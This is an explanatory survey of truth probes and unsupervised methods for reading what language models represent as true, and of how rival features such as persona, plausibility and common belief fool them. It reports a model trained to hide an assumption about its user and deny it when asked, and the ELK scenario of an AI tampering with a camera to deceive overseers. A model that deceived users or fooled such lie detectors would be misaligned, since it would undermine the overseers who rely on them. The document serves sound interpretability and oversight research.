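# Using interventions and environment shifts to identify how a language model represents truth

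## Truth probes and the features they may be reading instead

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activations. Researchers build these probes because language models sometimes output falsehoods even when they contain the correct information, and a reliable probe would reveal such cases. In most datasets of true and false statements, however, the true statements are also more likely as text, are the answers the prompt calls for, and match what most people believe. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly by reading one of these properties instead of truth. To distinguish between them, researchers can collect data under conditions where truth and the other properties diverge, or change a single factor in the prompt or inside the model and record the effect.

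### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of computations called layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from that token and the ones before it, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token. The vectors that the layers produce are called activations. A token's vector contains no information from later tokens, so a judgement about a whole sentence can appear only at the end of the sentence or later, and researchers usually take the activations from there.

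In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a dataset of statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Each city appears in one true statement and one false one. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs among the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" would not reveal whether a statement was true. They fed the statements to LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the layer 15 activations at the full stop ending each statement. When they plotted these along the two directions of greatest variation, the true statements separated from the false ones.

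A linear probe turns such a separation into a score. It multiplies each number in an activation *x* by a weight and adds up the results. The score is written *θ · x*, where *θ* is the list of weights and represents a direction in activation space. The simplest choice of *θ* is the difference in means, which is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but invented ones with two numbers each are enough to show the arithmetic.

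| Statement | True? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | (4, 1) | 5 |
| Toronto is in Canada | yes | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | no | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Chicago is in Canada | no | (2, 1) | 3 |

The true statements average (2, 1.5) and the false ones (1, 0.5), so *θ* is (1, 1) and each score is the sum of the two numbers. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the items backwards. The activations still carry the information in that case, and reversing the sign of *θ* would recover it.

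Many researchers instead fit *θ* by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels as well as possible. The two methods can disagree. Marks and Tegmark point out that if some other feature varies along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel the interference. The direction that classifies best then differs from the one along which the model stores truth.

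### Failure on negated statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that classified statements on one topic after training on others, which looked like evidence of a general truth feature. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a larger LLaMA model and got similar results, with about 82% accuracy on scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data. Then they negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, depending on the layer, on a set in which about half the statements were true. They next trained new probes on all the original topics, including the scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had learned something that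 tracked truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, and found that it mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

Adding more negated sentences to the training data would probably help, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such repairs can only go so far. Probes must be trained on statements that people can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage raises unemployment. The statements that remain are easy to verify online, acceptable to assert and commonly believed. On these, a probe that reads "true and commonly believed" will do as well as a probe that reads truth. A larger dataset of the same kind would have the same problem, because its statements would also have to be labelled with confidence. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their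 own data cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

### Truth, belief and assertion

"The model's truth representation" may refer to a feature that tracks what is true, what the model takes to be true (mistakes included), or what the model is about to assert. Truth, belief and assertion all agree when the statements are about well-known cities and the prompt is ordinary.

The truth, a model's working assumption and its assertion can all differ. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B that was trained at the UK's AI Security Institute to assume that its user is female and to deny this when asked. When asked to translate an English sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", and in its written reasoning it gave the user's gender as the reason. When the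 user asked directly, the model again stated in its reasoning that the user was female, but answered that it had no information. If the user is a man, the truth is "male", the model's working assumption is "female", and its assertion is that it does not know. A probe can only recover truths that the model represents, so no probe could recover "male" from such a conversation, because nothing in the activations carries that information.

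Belief is also harder to establish than behaviour. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, may now represent it as green, or may have learned to repeat the claim without judging whether it is true. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other groups had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence of an underlying belief in most of them. The working definition of default belief in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is whatever the model's ordinary assistant character says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question to check consistency, and discard questions the assistant gets wrong. Truth and default belief therefore coincide on all the remaining questions, so the data can separate belief from role-played assertion but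 not from truth.

### The rival features

A rival feature is any property other than truth that matches truth on the available data. Researchers have identified at least eight.

| Rival feature | What it records | A case in which it departs from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Whether the statement contains "not" | "Paris is not in Japan" contains "not" and is true |
| Output word | The word or letter that the model is about to produce | The true answer to "Is Paris in Japan?" is "No", so "Yes" does not mark truth |
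| Prescribed answer | The answer that the task or instruction calls for | Under an instruction to answer incorrectly, a compliant model puts Paris in Egypt (Marks and Tegmark) |
| Speaker's opinion | What somebody mentioned in the prompt thinks | The prompt reports that Alice thinks Chicago is in Canada |
| Persona's outlook | What the character that the model writes as holds true | A "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" denies that the Earth circles the Sun (von Klinski and colleagues) |
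| Plausibility | How probable the wording is | After "The city of Paris is not in", the likeliest country is France (Marks and Tegmark) |
| Common human belief | What most people think | "Humans have five senses" is familiar from school and not strictly true (Levinstein and Herrmann) |
| Prominence | Whatever varies most across the data | In a small model, number comparisons cluster by whether they contain "eighty" (Marks and Tegmark) |

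A single exchange can contain several of these features. In a game from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt states that an access flag is set to 1, and a user asks for its value. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival, and it must reply in a code that changes from trial to trial, for example L for 0 and K for 1. The truth is 1 in both cases, but the prescribed answer is 1 (letter K) for an ally and 0 (letter L) for a rival. The model's actual answer is a further label, which matches the prescribed answer only when the model plays correctly. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer because the two labels are identical on every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

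Plausibility is the alternative to truth that researchers have found easiest to test, because a model's own probabilities measure it. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but −0.63 when the statements were negated. They also trained probes on text with no factual content, labelled only by whether the last word was likely or unlikely. These plausibility probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false, whereas probes trained on both the city statements and their negations generalised well in the larger models. This is good evidence that the models represent something beyond plausibility, but it doesn't show which of the other candidates they represent.

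Von Klinski and colleagues put existing truth and lie probes through three tests on Llama 3.3 70B, each of which sets truth against one rival:

- For plausibility, the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer the likelier continuation. AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 1.00.
- For the persona's outlook, the prompt describes a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to voice the belief. Four probes scored 0.99 or above, and one scored 0.00.
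- For obedience to instructions, a close relative of the prescribed answer, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets. All the earlier probes but one scored between 0.03 and 0.39.

The exception on the obedience test was a probe whose direction its developers had reversed. It scored 0.96 there but 0.00 on the persona test. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The probes differ mainly in their training data, so the failures are better evidence of which rival features that data failed to separate from truth than of truth being absent from the activations. The researchers expect that many more rival features remain to be found.

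### Eliciting latent knowledge

A truth probe may instead be reading common human belief, because humans supply the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this difficulty before most of the work on truth probes. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast this footage correctly, and the problem is to extract that information.

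The natural approach is to train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training questions come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the forecast footage. Both give the same answers on the training questions, so they incur the same loss. When the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".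 Mistakes in the training labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator does not.

This worst-case argument shows that training on confident human labels permits the wrong reporter, but not how often it would produce one. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person itself, so it could act as the simulator only if the model already contained a feature for what people believe. It is reasonable to expect such a feature in a model trained on human writing.

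### Why a model might track truth at all

Some critics doubt that there is anything for a truth probe to find. Emily Bender and colleagues, and separately Murray Shanahan, have argued that a language model only predicts which words come next, and so has no need to distinguish true from false. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make it. Similarly, distinguishing truth from falsehood may help a model predict the next word. Because accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some settings, they conclude that whether a model tracks truth is largely an empirical question.

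*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a concrete mechanism by which a model could learn a truth feature. True statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is processing will predict the rest better. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements along a line, which lowered its prediction error. The paper also reports a corresponding pattern in pretrained language models. This mechanism makes a truth feature more likely, but it also makes some rival features more likely. A flat-earther's claims occur alongside other flat-earth claims, so a feature for the writer's outlook would lower prediction error for much the same reason.

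### Criteria for a belief-like representation

High accuracy does not show that a probe has found something the model treats as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

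*Accuracy* requires the decoded values to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Ordinary probe training optimises this criterion, but a probe can also meet it by reading any other feature that coincides with truth on the test set.

*Coherence* requires the values to be consistent with logic and meaning. A statement and its negation should get opposite values, a paraphrase should get the same value as the original, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Testing this doesn't require knowing which statements are true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so those two claims should get opposite values. But a feature that tracks what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as one that tracks truth.

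*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across subjects. If the model stored truth along the same line for cities and numbers but with the sign flipped, that would count as two methods. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this criterion as partly pragmatic. A model might track truth with different features for different subjects, and would then have something like beliefs without a single representation of them. Testing for uniformity requires data from shifted environments, with different topics, wordings, personas or instructions. The choice of shifts matters because a feature for common human belief would hold up equally well across geography, chemistry and history.

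*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces output, the way a belief guides action. Testing this requires interventions. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the advice changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, the model was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas. The test is harder to apply in general, because nobody has a full account of how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that shapes its output. A model trying to deceive its user, for example, would also benefit from true beliefs but would write something quite different. A change in output is also weak evidence when the output is only a verdict of "true" or "false", since intervening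 on the model's representation of the prescribed answer or the next word would change that verdict too.

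## Why searching without labels does not single out truth

Some researchers train probes without labels, so that the probe cannot learn the labellers' mistakes. Instead, they search the activations for a direction that satisfies rules of logic, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. This method could also be applied to questions that nobody can answer. But many features other than truth satisfy these rules equally well.

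### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the best-known label-free method. It turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes", written *x*⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No", written *x*⁻. One is true, but the researchers do not need to know which. They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

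The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so a probe could satisfy the rules of logic by detecting only the last word. The researchers therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. The two groups then have the same average and no longer form separate clusters.

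Next they train a linear probe that converts each normalised activation into a number *p* between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + [min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))]²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term, for confidence, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

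The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer right and one that gets every answer wrong can both reach zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so their evaluation used a small amount of label information. Choosing the better reading also means that no probe can score below 50%, and that a probe with random weights will often score above it.

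Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. To check that the method was not just reading the model's output, the researchers placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the method was evidently reading something other than the output. The test is weaker evidence that the model still represented the right answers when its context was wrong, because correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

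### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

The case for the method rested on the claim that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and take the probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Substituting these values into the loss gives:

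- Consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- Confidence: [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

The probe's averaged answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, so the classifier reproduces the arbitrary rule exactly. In the table below, *h* records whether the question mentions a city.

| Question | Correct answer | *h* (mentions a city) | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
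|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Hanoi in Poland? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, yet its loss is as low as a perfect truth probe's. Four questions allow 2⁴ = 16 different rules, and all of them have zero loss.

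A second theorem covers trained probes, which output values between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any desired set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. It replaces both of the first probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the first probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1. The proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

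Neither theorem predicts which probe will result from training, or shows that a linear probe can compute the arbitrary rule. When an activation contains more numbers than there are training texts, a linear probe can fit almost any set of answers to the training questions. The probe will work on new questions only if the activations contain a matching feature. The theorems refute the argument that the loss itself favours truth, but the outcome still depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to an earlier result that separate factors in data seemingly cannot be identified without supervision.

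### The experiments of 2023

To see which features training finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompts and trained 50 probes per method from different random starting weights. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two versions of Google's T5. They tested contrast-consistent search, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ vary most.

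The first experiment used film reviews, with pairs that called each review "positive" or "negative". Half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana", and the rest ended with "Shed". On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA, k-means and many of the contrast-consistent probes instead sorted the reviews by the added word. Probes trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected.

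Inserting "Banana" is unrealistic, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite, again at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment poorly. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

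Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may detect only whether two words match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text ending in "positive" repeats her word and the text ending in "negative" does not. A feature for repetition would give the same results as a feature for her opinion, so these results do not establish that the probes read her opinion.

A third experiment removed this shortcut by leaving Alice's opinion implicit. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the worked examples in the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer for companies. The final text had no answer from Alice. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, but they stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic. The contrast pairs had the form "Alice says" followed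 by a choice, so her wrong answer was also the more likely continuation and an accurate description of what she would say. The experiment therefore does not show whether the probes tracked Alice's outlook or the plausibility of the text.

The researchers also compared three wordings that somebody might use in good faith, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether an answer was true. Another added an instruction to read questions literally and avoid common myths, and a third attributed that instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both additions improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Differences on the T5 models were less systematic. Without labels, a researcher would have no principled way to choose among the wordings.

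Contrast-consistent search and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does not use the rules of logic, yet a version of it averaged 70.1% in Burns and colleagues' tests, close to the 71.2% of contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation that explains why. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is the average of *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence, and −2*ab* is positive when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Searching for logical consistency is thus much the same as searching for the direction along which the difference between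 the two halves of a pair varies most.

### Few truth-like features or many

In a companion post to the paper, Burns (2022) anticipated that other features might be consistent too, but expected them to be few enough that a researcher could list them all and then identify the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs will be roughly consistent. Adding more rules would not help much. For instance, requiring paraphrases to score alike would exclude "Banana" but not the beliefs of a political party.

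In an analysis of contrast-consistent search that Farquhar and colleagues cite, Fabien Roger constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. When each new probe had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. The twenty directions do not necessarily represent twenty features, because many different planes can divide the same two clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes that divide the data in the same way are equivalent for most purposes.

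Another result also leaves the number of features unsettled. Removing one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activation, reduced the accuracy of probes trained with and without labels to about 50%. This would be expected if there were a single feature, but it also happens with artificial data in which two independent features each predict the label. Two candidates are rivals only if they give different answers to some question, so counting them requires such questions.

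### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method by removing distractions before training. They first asked why "Banana" interfered, since the word appears in both halves of a pair and should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. They suggest that its effect remains because models also represent combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana".

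Suppose that, along some direction, *x*⁺ minus *x*⁻ is 5 for every "Banana" review and 1 for every "Shed" review. Ordinary normalisation subtracts the overall average, 3, which leaves +2 and −2, so a probe can sort the reviews perfectly by the added word. Normalising each group separately subtracts 5 from one and 1 from the other, which leaves 0 for every review.

To find the groups without labels, they average the two activations in each pair and run a clustering algorithm on the averages. Whatever differs between the two halves, including truth, should cancel in the average, so the clusters should reflect only what the halves share. On Mistral-7B, an open model, this had the following effect on accuracy:

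| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The study also found the problem somewhat milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, most contrast-consistent probes on Mistral-7B classified sentiment poorly, but only a few tracked her opinion. On three models, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result for her implied opinion, and probes with either normalisation were highly accurate.

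Cluster normalisation had almost no effect on sensitivity to wording. On CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading questions, PCA scored 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with either the literal or the professor prompt, regardless of normalisation. A probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts. The feature was therefore available under every wording, and the wording changed only how prominent it was.

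The method can remove only what both halves of a pair share. A feature for what most people believe changes when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", just as truth does, so both cancel in the average and the method removes neither. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

### Comparing harmful and safe statements

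Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend contrast-consistent search with a further check. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead", and attach "Yes" and "No" to each. A trained probe then gives four probabilities per pair. One of their two measures, the contradiction index, is

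*p*(safe, Yes) × *p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No) × *p*(harmful, No)

and is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The other measure, polar consistency, compares agreement with one statement to rejection of its opposite, and is ideally close to zero.

The researchers applied these measures to 16 models. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this shifted the two measures by about 0.3 on average, whereas changing how the pairs expressed their opposition shifted them by less than 0.1. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones in the negation dataset contained "not", so the word's presence alone could not separate them. Together, these results are good evidence that the probes depended on the meaning of the negation.

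A probe can score perfectly on both the contradiction index and polar consistency without having found truth. For example, a feature for whether a statement is socially acceptable is 1 for (safe, Yes) and (harmful, No), and 0 for the other two combinations. Its contradiction index is then 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and its polar consistency is also zero, so both scores are perfect. Sadiekh and colleagues say their method is meant to check whether a probe stays consistent when a statement is reversed. This makes it a diagnostic, and they do not present it as a better probe.

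### Labels that predict one another

A newer family of methods works with the model's answers instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true/false labels that fit together. The score of a set of labels is

*U* = *α* × Σ log *P*(label *i* | all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

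where *P* is the probability that the pretrained model assigns and *α* is a weight. The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can infer each label from the rest. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right.

The search begins with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes when the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The final labels serve as training data or as examples in a prompt.

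Accuracy is much higher than in the earlier work. On TruthfulQA, a Llama model trained on these labels reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% when trained on correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. On grade-school maths, the figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%, in the same order. Part of the gap with contrast-consistent search may come from comparing a fully trained model with a linear probe. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average matched one trained with human labels.

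They argue that mutual predictability answers the objection of Farquhar and colleagues, because the labels must form a single concept that the model understands as well as avoid contradiction. The TruthfulQA result supports this to some extent. The benchmark's questions exploit common misconceptions, so labels that followed popular belief should have scored badly. But the labels could still follow something other than truth, such as the outlook of a well-informed sceptic, whose verdicts would match the correct answers on such questions.

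Nothing in the score is specific to truth. With a different prompt, the same algorithm identified the gender of bloggers with about 80% accuracy, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applied it to moral judgements. The algorithm also cannot find a concept that is not prominent. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked only which poem was better, and the algorithm was no more accurate than guessing.

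*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model, and proves that such self-improvement methods work when the pretrained model is a good approximation of the process that generated the data. For questions of fact, this suggests that the pretrained model must already assign a higher likelihood to the correct set of answers than to its rivals. If the training text repeats a shared mistake, the mistaken answers may be more coherent than the correct ones.

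### Stress tests in 2026

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested simpler procedures to see which parts of internal coherence maximization matter. One of them, bootstrapping, repeatedly puts the model's own answers back into the prompt as examples. It produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then tested bootstrapping, contrast-consistent search, PCA and several other methods on data with prominent rival features.

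In one test, Llama 3.1 8B compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

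In another test, the model judged political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA directions gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. Explicitly asking about correctness was therefore not enough to make those methods find it, although political leaning may have been relatively easier to find because such statements are hard for a small model to check.

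The tests also exposed a weakness in normalisation. If every solution in the training data is correct, every text that affirms one is true, so subtracting the average removes information about truth along with information about the last word. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did get worse in that case. The same argument should apply when every solution is incorrect, but both methods then did as well as before or better, which surprised the researchers. On questions without a correct answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership, the label-free methods were about as confident as on maths problems.

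Labels from easier tasks did not solve these problems. One probe learned from labelled comparisons of numbers, and others combined such labels with a label-free loss or pooled many directions. Some combinations helped with particular distractions, but none worked reliably. All these tests used Llama models that answered without written reasoning, so effect sizes may differ in stronger systems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since people would use label-free methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

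## What invariance across environments can and cannot single out

A rival feature that agrees with truth in one dataset may agree with it less often in another. This suggests collecting data under several conditions and keeping only the features whose relation to truth stays the same in all of them. Statisticians developed this method to find causes, and machine-learning researchers adapted it to neural networks. The method can exclude many rivals of truth, but only those whose relation to truth changes across the chosen conditions, and its main form needs truth labels.

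### Environments and invariant predictors

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass, so a classifier can score well by detecting green, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Cows have the same shape in both countries, but the link between "cow" and "green" depends on where the pictures come from. Researchers usually shuffle such collections together before training, which destroys this evidence.

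An environment is a condition under which researchers collect data, such as a country, a prompt wording or a persona. Each environment *e* has its own probability distribution over inputs *X* and labels *Y*. For a truth probe, *X* is an activation and *Y* is the truth label. A feature Φ(*X*) supports an invariant predictor if a single classifier, applied to that feature, is the best possible one in every environment. With the usual loss functions, this means that the average label for a given value of the feature is the same everywhere:

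E[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*] in environment *e* = E[*Y* | Φ(*X*) = *h*] in environment *e*′

for every value *h* that occurs in both.

### A worked example

Suppose a model represents whether each statement is true and whether the persona it is writing as endorses the statement. Both features are +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the label is +1 for true statements and −1 for false. In environment A the persona is a nurse, who judges 90% of the statements correctly. In environment B it is an astrologer, who judges 60% correctly. In each environment, half the statements are true, and the persona is wrong about true statements as often as about false ones.

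Regression predicts the label by multiplying a feature by a coefficient. With this coding, the best coefficient is the average of feature × label, a product that is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree. For persona endorsement, the coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in environment A and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in environment B.

| Feature | Agreement with truth in A | Coefficient in A | Agreement with truth in B | Coefficient in B |
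|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Persona endorsement | 90% | 0.8 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Common human belief | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The coefficient for persona endorsement changes, so the invariance test excludes that feature. Truth keeps a coefficient of 1 and passes. Common human belief also passes, because in this example most people are right about every statement. That assumption is realistic when researchers choose statements they can label with confidence. Adding more personas would not exclude common belief, since what most people believe does not depend on which character the model is playing.

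### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that some subset *S*\* of the candidate features predicts the label by the same rule in every environment:

*Y* = *μ* + *X* · *γ* + *ε*

Here *μ* is a constant, and the coefficients *γ* are non-zero only for the features in *S*\*. The noise *ε* has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the features in *S*\*. The features may have any distribution.

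The procedure goes through every subset *S* of the features and tests whether such a rule could hold using only the features in *S*. It then returns the features that all the accepted subsets share:

*Ŝ* = the intersection of all subsets *S* that the test does not reject

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most *α*, then *S*\* is among the accepted subsets with probability at least 1 − *α*. When *S*\* is accepted, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only features in *S*\*, so the procedure returns a feature outside *S*\* with probability at most *α*. In a causal model, the direct causes of *Y* satisfy the assumption as long as no environment intervenes on *Y*. The researcher does not need to know which features each environment changed.

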